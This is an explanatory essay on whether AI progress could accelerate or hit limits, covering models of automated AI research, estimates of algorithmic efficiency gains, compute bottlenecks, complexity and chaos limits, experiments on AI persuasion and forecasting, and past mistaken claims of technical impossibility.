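In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, Benjamin Jones (2008) argues that as knowledge grows, people must learn more before they can add to it. They can study for more years, which leaves fewer for inventing, or learn a narrower subject, which makes them depend on colleagues. The microprocessor, for example, began as one engineer's idea, but he and his closest colleague didn't know how to turn their design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who may have been the only person in the world who knew how.

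Jones looked for both responses in 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999:

- **Teams grew.** The average patent listed 1.73 inventors at the start of the period and 2.33 at the end. Teams grew in all 36 of the technical categories he checked.
- **Inventors started later.** Among people who first patented something between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age rose by 0.66 years per decade.
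- **Inventors specialised.** People who worked alone became about 6 per cent less likely per decade to switch fields between one patent and the next.

The evidence on age is the weakest. Patents don't record birth dates, so Jones searched a public website for them and found a unique match for 56,281 inventors, who weren't a random sample. Larger teams could also have other causes, such as companies becoming more willing to name contributors on patents.

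The average age at first invention was about 29 in nearly every field, which is surprising if deeper subjects take longer to learn. Team size varied much more, from 1.41 people for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs. Jones argues that few people would choose a career that took years longer to enter and paid no better, so training takes about as long in every field, and people in deeper fields learn a smaller part of the subject.

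This limit applies to human researchers because each of them starts life knowing nothing. An AI model also has to learn, but developers can copy a trained model as often as they like without repeating the training. A single model can know both immunology and chip design. AI could therefore relieve the burden of knowledge even if it were no cleverer than a good specialist. It wouldn't necessarily help with the other problem, that the remaining ideas may be harder to find however much a researcher knows.

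### What happens when AI does the research

Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, published a model of innovation in 1995 that economists now apply to AI. It treats growth as a contest between research effort and the rising difficulty of ideas:

**growth rate ∝ R^λ ÷ A^β**

Here R is research effort and A is the level of the technology. For AI, A is *algorithmic efficiency*, which doubles when developers need half as much compute to train an equally good model. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly.

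The ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, is the number of times output doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In the chip industry, density doubled about 21 times while effort doubled about four times, so r was roughly 5. So ideas can become much harder to find while r stays high. But little of the research that improved chips was automated, so progress still depended on outside money and people.

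Suppose that AI does all the research on AI, using a fixed number of chips, and that doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the amount of research it can do. Suppose also that nobody duplicates work, so λ is 1. Each doubling then gives the next one twice the workforce, but the next one also takes 2^(1/r) times as much work:

- If r is 0.5, the next doubling takes four times the work. With twice the workforce, it takes twice as long, and progress **fades**.
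- If r is 1, it takes twice the work and therefore the same time, and progress **holds** its pace.
- If r is 2, it takes only 1.4 times the work. It is over in 71 per cent of the time, and progress **accelerates**.

The differences soon become enormous. The table shows what would happen if the first doubling took a year.

| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Total time for ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) |
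|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years | about 1,000 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4 months | 3.3 years |

With r at 2, the formula would fit an infinite number of doublings into about three and a half years. That can't happen, so r must fall as software approaches its limit, which Forethought guessed was 12 orders of magnitude away, or about 40 doublings. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model in which rising difficulty can also end a period of self-reinforcing progress. Such a period can begin before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can be rapid without being self-reinforcing.

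As Cunningham and colleagues point out, machines able to design better machines need not set off an intelligence explosion if each improvement makes the next one hard enough to find. The model is thus a correction to I. J. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Every row of the table is possible even if AI research is fully automated.

### How fast do AI's methods improve?

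When a field grows steadily, r is the number of times its output doubles for each doubling of its research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from the growth in staff and chips that effort in AI research has tripled each year. They also take algorithmic progress to be threefold a year, which makes r equal to 1, the boundary between fading and accelerating progress. A small error in either number would change the outcome, and estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely.

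The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They concluded that better methods had cut the compute needed to reach a given performance 22,000-fold, or about 2.8-fold a year. Researchers still use the figure as a benchmark, although its data predate models trained to reason at length.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to bring the estimate up to date. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. To find out how much compute alone adds, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained by the same method. They then credited better methods with whatever improvement the extra compute couldn't explain:

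**yearly gain in efficiency = e^(capability added by better methods ÷ capability added by compute)**

The fraction divides the capability gained in a year, about 0.30 units on their scale, by the capability gained from multiplying compute by e (about 2.7), which averages 0.168 units. The result is about 1.77, so a year's gain equals the gain from multiplying compute by e^1.77, or about six.

Any error in the fraction goes into an exponent, which makes the estimate uncertain. The method requires families of models that differ only in size, and Ho, Denain and colleagues had enough data for three such families, with four models in each. Two families give fourfold and fivefold progress a year, while the third gives twentyfold, for reasons they couldn't explain. Their full range is from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. The central estimate rose to ninefold when they looked at the models with the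 best methods instead of the most capable models.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models and removed well-known improvements one at a time to measure how much compute each saved. Most saved less than half. Multiplying the separate savings together gave a factor of 21.7, but the improvements overlapped, and using them all together reduced compute only 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for methods they hadn't tested, the total was less than a hundredfold, far below 22,000.

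They found most of the missing progress by training larger models. The transformer replaced an older design called the LSTM, which reads text in order and keeps a running summary. A transformer needed about an eighth of an LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a more demanding one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a saving of about 350-fold. A better balance between a model's size and its training data, which developers adopted after DeepMind's work in 2022, also saves more compute in larger runs.

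These two changes account for 88 per cent of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, counted in orders of magnitude. Their total is a 3,360-fold saving, or about 2.1-fold a year. But their largest transformers had only 29 million adjustable numbers, and the result depends on extrapolating a trend across several orders of magnitude of compute. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out better training data, which some researchers consider the main source of progress.

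If they are right, a measured rate of progress partly reflects how fast companies have been buying computers. The rate also depends on the baseline model. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each word and roughly halves the compute needed. A series of ever larger models of this kind appears to gain 63 per cent in efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold.

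Cunningham and colleagues also list two estimates that cover all of a model's training, including the stages after it has learned to predict text. Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimate 3.5-fold a year, and Anson Ho (2026) estimates tenfold. The last column of the table gives the value of r that each estimate implies if research effort triples every year.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
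|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 0.7 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8-fold | 0.9 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 1.6 (0 to 3.6) |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The estimates fall on both sides of 1, so we can't tell from r alone whether AI research would speed up or slow down once AI was doing it. The higher values may also be overestimates, because research effort has probably more than tripled in the past year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

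### Is AI speeding up its own research?

The worked example assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the research that gets done. In reality, better algorithms produce a more capable model, and the more capable model makes research somewhat faster. Cunningham and colleagues allow for both steps, so their condition for acceleration has three factors, each measured as a proportional gain:

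**r × effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency > 1**

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. On their figures, a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. Research effort has recently had to triple each year to keep producing those seven points. For AI to sustain this pace without more people or chips, each seven-point gain would have to triple research effort, or raise it by roughly 15 per cent per point.

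They estimate the current figure at about 9 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. At that time, AI had no clear benefit for experienced programmers, and one influential trial found that it slowed them down. In April 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. At that rate, if a company kept its staff and computing fixed, each doubling of efficiency would take about a third longer than the one before.

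There are good reasons to think that 9 per cent is too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely exaggerated. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which would be 2 to 4 per cent per point over the same 16 points. Salaries are also only part of the cost of research. By one estimate, they make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If their share of research costs is similar, making staff four times as productive raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent per point.

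But the gain from each point may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points wouldn't show. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average gain would still be 9 per cent per point, but each of the last four points would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and their calculation doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

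The higher estimates of algorithmic progress leave the threshold roughly unchanged. On its own, sixfold progress instead of threefold would raise r to 1.6 and lower the threshold from 15 per cent to about 9. But Ho, Denain and colleagues reach a figure as high as sixfold partly because they find that extra compute adds relatively little capability. Better algorithms work much like extra compute, so they would add less capability too, which roughly offsets the faster progress. The important quantity is how much models would improve in a year if training compute stayed the same. Ho, Denain and colleagues put this at 0.3 units on their scale, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, which is much narrower than the range of 1 to 50.

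Direct evidence on how well AI does research is mixed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models usually beat people at well-defined optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complicated debugging. When Anthropic compared its models with its researchers on decisions about what to do next in AI research, its 2025 models made the better choice half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Anthropic also reports that its engineers add about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, but discoveries don't necessarily increase in proportion to code. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, agents that handled the engineering well still produced two papers that the experts rejected.

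This unevenness could make an acceleration short-lived. Suppose that two parts of training a model each account for half the cost, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times cheaper lowers the total cost from 100 to 55, and making it free lowers the total only to 50. AI could therefore at most double efficiency until it learned to improve the other part as well. Cunningham and colleagues call such a short-lived acceleration a "growth spurt" and expect AI to help most where a computer can easily check the result. They also think that AI could speed up progress in narrow skills such as programming and mathematics well before it does so in the wider range of work that the economy needs.

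### Can more researchers make up for missing computers?

New ideas about AI have to be tested, which takes computing power. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or serving users. If AI gave such a company ten times as many researchers but no more chips, each researcher could run only a tenth as many experiments.

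How much a shortage of computing would slow research depends on how well thinking can replace testing. If researchers and computing are *complements*, like drivers and lorries, extra researchers are useless without extra chips. If each can partly replace the other, and salaries are a third of the cost, ten times as many researchers would multiply research effort by about 2.2. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied how companies responded when the price of computing changed relative to wages to see which case is closer to the truth, but their results were inconclusive.

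One reply is that better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips. If a method halves the compute needed to train a model, the company can test twice as many ideas. Better researchers waste fewer experiments, and the comparison of research decisions suggests that AI is improving at this. More capable models also bring in more revenue, which a company can spend on chips.

Experiments that use less computing help only if small tests predict what will work in a large model. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage was modest in small models and grew with scale, so a team with little computing could have missed its importance. Some methods might do worse than existing ones in a small test and better in a large run. If the most valuable ideas are like this, experiments have to grow along with the models, and AI researchers can't get around a shortage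 of chips by being clever.

A shortage of compute would also limit the use of ideas already found. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, better algorithms stop raising capability once there is too little training compute to exploit them. Nobody has shown that AI works this way. But companies' computing power will probably soon grow more slowly because of limits on chips, power and money. If much of the past progress in algorithms depended on scale, that progress will slow too, just when AI would have to supply more of the research.

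Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could measure how serious the problem is by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of staff and computing and comparing their progress. Because that would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both.

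## Are there problems that more intelligence cannot solve?

Some problems have no solution that thinking could find. Others get harder so quickly that a far better mind does only slightly better than a good one. If most of the problems that matter are of these two kinds, AI could go well beyond human intelligence and still change fairly little.

### Shrinking gains

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017), the computer scientist Toby Walsh gives several arguments of this kind against the idea that machine intelligence will run away exponentially. He isn't sceptical about AI in general and predicted that it would surpass people within 30 or 40 years.

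Walsh points out that a system could improve itself forever without its intelligence ever passing a fixed limit. If its intelligence starts at 100 points, the first improvement adds 50, and each later improvement adds half as much as the one before, its intelligence will always stay below 200.

The arithmetic is right, but the ceiling depends entirely on each improvement being half as large as the last. If each were 90 per cent as large, the ceiling would be 600. If the second improvement were half of the first, the third a third of it, the fourth a quarter, and so on, there would be no ceiling, although progress would become very slow. Diminishing returns therefore don't prove that a ceiling exists, and nobody can estimate the height of any ceiling without measuring how fast the returns diminish.

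Walsh also suggests that the complexity of intelligence may limit it. His example is Dunbar's number, which estimates from the brain and group sizes of primates that a human group can have between 100 and 250 stable relationships. He sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to such a limit, and little reason to think that the limit is far above us.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, argues that intelligence must be finite because every other physical quantity is, and asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" In some kinds of thinking, such as chess, we are not. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human chess player in history, reached a peak rating of 2882, while a leading program of 2016 had a rating of 3358. With that gap, the program should take about 94 per cent of the points. This is consistent with Kelly's view of intelligence as many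 separate abilities. He accepts that machines already exceed people in several of them, but doubts that any one machine will exceed us in all.

Chess can't show whether human intelligence in general is near the maximum. Readers of *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, a forum post that defends a view like Kelly's, thought it unlikely, since evolution selected for many things besides intelligence and was limited to biological materials. The post's author replied that nobody knows whether intelligence could go a thousand times higher or would level off just above the cleverest people. Gains that look small in one unit can also be enormous in another. Another reader noted that gorillas have 56 per cent as many neurons in the cortex as humans do, yet humans are far more than twice as useful to an employer.

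### Ten more bits

Some limits on problem solving are mathematically proven. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. If such a program existed, a programmer could write a second program that would run the first on its own code and then do the opposite of what the first predicted, making the prediction wrong. As Walsh notes, no growth in performance will make such a problem solvable.

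Many other problems are solvable in principle but take too long. An encryption key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and if the cipher has no weakness, the only way to find the key is to try them. Each extra bit doubles the work, so:

**extra bits = log₂ (increase in computing power)**

Suppose that an organisation can try every 70-bit key in a year. With a thousand times as much computing power, it could try every 80-bit key in the same time, because log₂ 1,000 is about 10. With a million times as much, it could try every 90-bit key. Forethought's estimates for better chips and more energy on Earth come to 11 orders of magnitude, which would add 37 bits and bring the total to 107. Many keys in everyday use have 256 bits. Each doubling of computing power adds only one bit, so exponential growth in computing produces only linear progress on a problem like this.

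### A few more days of forecast

Prediction has a similar limit. In a *chaotic* system, tiny differences between two starting states grow exponentially. If the first measurement is wrong by δ₀, then after a time t the error has grown to about δ₀e^(λt). The growth rate λ is called the *Lyapunov exponent*. A forecast is useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest error the user can put up with, so:

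**length of useful forecast = (1/λ) × ln (Δ/δ₀)**

Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by ln 1,000 ÷ λ, or about 6.9/λ, where λ is the exponential growth rate of the error. That is about ten times the error's doubling time. If errors double every day, this adds ten days, whether the forecast used to reach five days ahead or fifty. Adding another ten days would require another thousandfold improvement in the instruments. A more intelligent forecaster can build a better model of the system, but once the model is good, the remaining error comes from the measurements.

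Weather is less predictable than this formula implies, because small errors grow faster than large ones. An error about one cloud can double within hours, while an error about a storm system takes days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz therefore argued in 1969 that each refinement of the measurements would extend the forecast by less than the one before, as in Walsh's example, and that no amount of refinement would extend it past a certain limit. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* puts that limit at about 15 days. Forecasts are already useful for perhaps ten days, so even an unlimited intelligence could add only about five.

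However, chaos rules out less than it seems to. Nobody can forecast London's weather on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January, and many practical questions are about averages like these. An unstable system may also be easy to control. A child can keep a broom balanced on a fingertip by watching it and moving the finger, even though nobody can predict which way it would fall.

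### How hard problems get solved anyway

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen considers nearly every step of the argument from hard problems questionable or false. According to this argument, most important problems get exponentially harder as they grow, so the best problem solver can handle only slightly larger ones than its rivals. Solving those would bring only slightly larger rewards, which would add up to very little.

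The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes, and no known method avoids exponential growth in computing time in the worst case. Even so, researchers have found the shortest route for a list of 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.05 per cent longer than the best possible one. Real maps are much easier than the worst case because a good method can discard huge numbers of bad routes without checking each one. A delivery company can also accept a route that is 0.05 per cent too long. Guerzhoy objected on similar grounds to the proof that human-like AI is unattainable, because that proof also required a method that works on every possible pattern.

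Sometimes it's easier to change the problem. Branwen lists ways America's National Security Agency got around encryption without trying every key. It intercepted computers in the post and planted hardware in them, stole keys, and arranged for weaknesses in widely used software. The agency could read the messages this way even though a thousandfold increase in computing power would still only have let it search keys ten bits longer.

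Complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty. A reader discussing Branwen's essay on LessWrong observed that sorting a list is easy and simulating quantum mechanics is hard, much as the theory suggests. Walsh also considers approximations, and says that for some kinds of problem even a superhuman intelligence won't find a good one. Encryption is an example, since a nearly correct key is useless. But such limits apply to human brains as well. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that machines wouldn't have to solve these problems in general to defeat humanity, only to have better rough methods than ours.

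A small advantage can also decide a contest. A player who wins 55 per cent of rounds will win about 84 per cent of 101-round matches and about 99.9 per cent of 1,001-round matches. Branwen makes the same point with the chess program, which would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches against Carlsen if it won 94 per cent of single games. This is a good reply where success means beating someone else, as in business or war. It doesn't apply to treating a disease, because a slightly better treatment cures only slightly more people.

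### What thinking can't replace

Ramez Naam, whose arguments Branwen was answering, had named protein folding as a problem that can become exponentially hard. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most test proteins almost as accurately as a laboratory could measure them. It learned patterns that hold for the proteins found in nature, the kind of shortcut Branwen had in mind, and did not solve the general problem.

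But AlphaFold learned those patterns from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had measured over several decades. Its dependence on that work supports another of Kelly's arguments, which is against "thinkism", his word for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that nobody can discover how cells age by reading everything already written about them, and that physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations don't remove the need for experiments, because they run faster than reality only by leaving something out, and someone has to check that the omission didn't matter.

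Suppose a new drug takes ten years, with two spent on ideas and eight on trials. Instant thinking would save only the first two years. But a cleverer researcher would also pick better candidates. If better choices raised the share of candidates that survive trials from one in ten to one in two, each success would need a fifth as many trials, although each trial would take just as long. Kelly expects AI to speed up discovery significantly, and objects mainly to the idea that it would do so instantly. The need for experiments limits how fast AI can produce results, but doesn't by itself limit what AI can eventually achieve.

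### Have people already reached the limit?

Most of these arguments are hard to test because they don't name a task or a level of performance. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, named both in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that much of the error in both areas is *irreducible*, meaning that it comes from chance in the events themselves, and that skilled people already do about as well as anyone could.

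Forecasting shows how this would work. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, then:

**expected score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²**

The first term is the irreducible error. For an event with a true probability of 70 per cent, it is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. A forecaster who says 60 per cent averages 0.22, and one who says 50 per cent averages 0.25. If professionals already average 0.22, no machine, however intelligent, can improve on them by more than 0.01.

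The weak point is that p depends on what the forecaster can find out. A machine that films a coin leaving the thumb can predict the toss better than a spectator can. Similarly, a forecaster who reads more may face a smaller irreducible error, so only experiments can show how close people are to the limit. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to the essay, says the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be.

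### Persuasion

AI was more persuasive than human experts in a large test in 2025 and 2026. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in the UK and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a policy proposal on a scale of 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much further each group of persuaders moved opinion than a chat unrelated to politics did.

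| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice, after thousands of conversations at work | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About three hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
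| AI | Written instructions | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, and the best of them could win £1,000. Coaching showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their own past conversations, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. No human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

If skilled people had been close to the limit of persuasion, the AI could not have beaten them by this much. But its advantage apparently came from writing more and faster, not from deeper thinking. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, whether or not the claims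 were true. Human persuaders seem to have been limited by how fast they could type and recall facts.

The fourth experiment came closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, because giving cost the participants money. Each could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Still, giving part of a £1 bonus to a good cause is hardly acting against one's own interests. The results refute the idea that expert persuaders are near a ceiling, at least among strangers who communicate by text, but not the prediction as written.

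The effects also faded. When the team recontacted participants from the first three experiments, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 to a level that could have been zero. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. There may be a limit on how long one conversation can change a mind, even if people aren't close to the limit on how large the initial change can be. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would make the change last.

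### Forecasting

The gap between humans and AI is smaller in forecasting. The platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best AI forecasting programs, or bots, on 99 questions in the first months of 2026. The bots couldn't see the professionals' answers. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bot team scored −1.25, slightly worse than the professionals, but the difference could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

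On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The Cup is weaker evidence than the team contest, because the human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world. Its scoring also rewards forecasts for staying close to the truth for longest, which favours programs that can update at any hour. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, describes such tournament successes as more like exhibition results than wins in strict head-to-head contests.

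In a third comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute judged in July that AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own continually updated set of questions.

None of this yet contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people. So far, AI has roughly caught up with those people. Irreducible error would make AI catch up and then stop improving. The bots have improved so fast recently that stopping at exactly this level would look like a coincidence, but many of the questions in these contests weren't about geopolitics, and 99 questions are too few to detect a small lead.

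There are some signs that human forecasts had room for improvement. A developer at the AI company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, which would be difficult if market prices already reflected everything that anyone could know. However, a market with many traders will always have a few spectacular winners, and this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. The way the bots work is better evidence. To answer one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents of Ethiopia's electoral board. *Tetlock Among the Machines* estimates that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take its human author a week. Some of the forecasting error that looked irreducible probably arose because nobody had time to do the reading.

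The bots will stop improving in this way once they have read everything relevant, and some kinds of forecast are harder. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still rate AI below top forecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The Metaculus contests also test forecasts only months ahead, whereas governments often need to look years ahead, and capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check their long-range predictions. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027. If the bots' lead then stays small as the models improve, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about where the ceiling is.

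## How have past claims of technical limits turned out?

Experts declared limits on machines long before anyone built an AI system, and both sides of the AI debate cite their record. Some of those limits were overcome within months, while others have held for centuries. Several confident predictions of progress have also failed.

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science writer Arthur C. Clarke divided mistaken claims of impossibility into two groups. In a *failure of nerve*, an expert has all the facts needed to see that something is possible but won't accept the conclusion. In a *failure of imagination*, the expert reasons well from the known facts, but a crucial fact is still undiscovered. A careful reader could have caught a failure of nerve at the time, but not a failure of imagination.

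### Powered flight

Clarke's examples of a failure of nerve include Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American astronomers of his day. Today in Science History dates Newcomb's magazine article on the outlook for the flying machine to 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers first flew. In the version in his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (Newcomb, 1906), he considered it demonstrated, as completely as any physical fact could be, that known materials and forces could not produce a practical long-distance flying machine. By the time the book came out, the Wrights had flown 24 miles without landing.

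Newcomb's main argument was geometric. If an inventor doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight grows eightfold (2³) but its wing area only fourfold (2²), so each square metre of wing must carry twice the weight. A newspaper summary, *The Prospects for Flying*, confirms that he was already using this argument in the 1903 article. He concluded that the first successful machine would be the smallest possible one, and that a watchmaker would build it.

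The geometry is correct, but it applies only to machines of the same design. Newcomb knew this and conceded that a large machine could work like many small ones joined together, as Alexander Graham Bell had suggested. He also explained that a wing can carry any weight if it moves fast enough. Lift grows with the square of speed, so a machine twice the size has to fly only about 41 per cent faster.

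In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), Newcomb asked for a metal so light and rigid that a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick would weigh no more than a ton and be as stiff as a board. The Wrights did without such a metal by stretching cloth over wooden ribs and bracing two wings, one above the other, with struts and wires like a bridge. This gave them 47 square metres of stiff wing on a machine that weighed about 275 kilograms without its pilot.

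Newcomb also thought that a pilot who slowed down would drop like a stone. Yet Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 gliding flights in Germany in the 1890s before a crash killed him. Evidence that flight was possible existed in 1903, so Clarke's label fits. In 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted Newcomb's sentence alongside news that a pilot had flown between the two cities.

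### Atomic energy

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, spoke about splitting atoms at a meeting of the British Association. His exact words are uncertain. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in *Nature*, says he warned that hopes of getting power this way were "the merest moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a more careful version, in which he spoke only of what was possible with the means and knowledge of the time. In a third version, he doubted that anyone would ever control atomic energy well enough to give it commercial value.

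Rutherford's grounds for the remark are clearer. Physicists at his laboratory had been firing protons at lithium. A proton accelerated through 700,000 volts released about 25 times its own energy if it split a lithium nucleus, so the method would break even if one proton in 25 did so. Far fewer than one in a million did. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) calls Rutherford's remark perfectly reasonable in this context, and compares the scheme to fuelling an engine with antimatter made at the particle laboratory CERN. It also cites the historian John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford was well aware of the possibilities.

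Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech in a London newspaper and started looking for a way round the problem. He thought of using neutrons, which James Chadwick had identified in Rutherford's laboratory the year before. Neutrons carry no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, a single split nucleus could split two more, then four, with no further energy from outside. After 80 doublings about 10²⁴ nuclei would have split, the number in roughly half a kilogram of uranium.

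Szilard didn't know whether any element could sustain a chain reaction. He first suspected beryllium, partly because physicists had published a wrong value for the mass of helium. Chemists in Berlin discovered in late 1938 that neutrons split uranium, and the first attempt at a chain reaction succeeded on 2 December 1942, according to the American Nuclear Society's *80 years ago, Leo Szilard envisioned neutron chain reaction*.

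Clarke classified Rutherford's mistake as a failure of imagination, which seems fair. Nobody knew about uranium fission in 1933, so even Szilard had only an idea for a patent. Rutherford was also right about the technique he was discussing, since accelerated protons have never been a practical source of power.

### Printing chips with light

Chip makers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask and focusing it onto silicon coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Because light is a wave, the image blurs at small scales. The physicist Ernst Abbe worked out the limit in the 19th century:

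**smallest repeat distance = wavelength ÷ (2 × numerical aperture)**

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. A larger aperture or a shorter wavelength produces finer detail.

Engineers have repeatedly predicted the end of optical lithography. According to Bowden (2004), technologists in the early 1970s expected it to stop working at features of about 2 micrometres (2,000 nanometres). In the 1980s the expected limit was 1 micrometre, and SiliconIndia's *The triumph of modern lithography* reports that the industry planned to switch to X-rays, which needed much more expensive equipment. Henderson was already studying the method's "unexpectedly long old age" in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1994).

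Markov describes how chipmakers got past an apparent limit on transistor size. Their lasers produced light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and the best lenses had a numerical aperture of 1.4. Dividing the wavelength by twice the numerical aperture gives 69 nanometres, so the lasers shouldn't have been able to make transistors with 65-nanometre features. Manufacturers still used them for the 45-nanometre generation of chips, then the 22-nanometre, and by 2014 the 14-nanometre.

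They did this in several ways:

- They lit the mask from chosen angles, which sharpens some patterns at the expense of others.
- They used software to work out how the image would blur and shifted the edges of the mask to compensate. The mask no longer had to look like the circuit it produced.
- They printed one set of lines, then printed a second set in the gaps. SPIE's *Fab Future*, published by a society for optics, put the cost of this double patterning at about twice that of a single pattern.

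By 2016, Flagello reported in *Forecasting Optical Lithography* that factories were printing features about 10 nanometres across, a twentieth of the laser's wavelength. Markov notes that researchers had meanwhile shown that live viruses could arrange materials at a very small scale. Known viruses are more than 20 nanometres across, so the old lasers were printing features smaller than the viruses.

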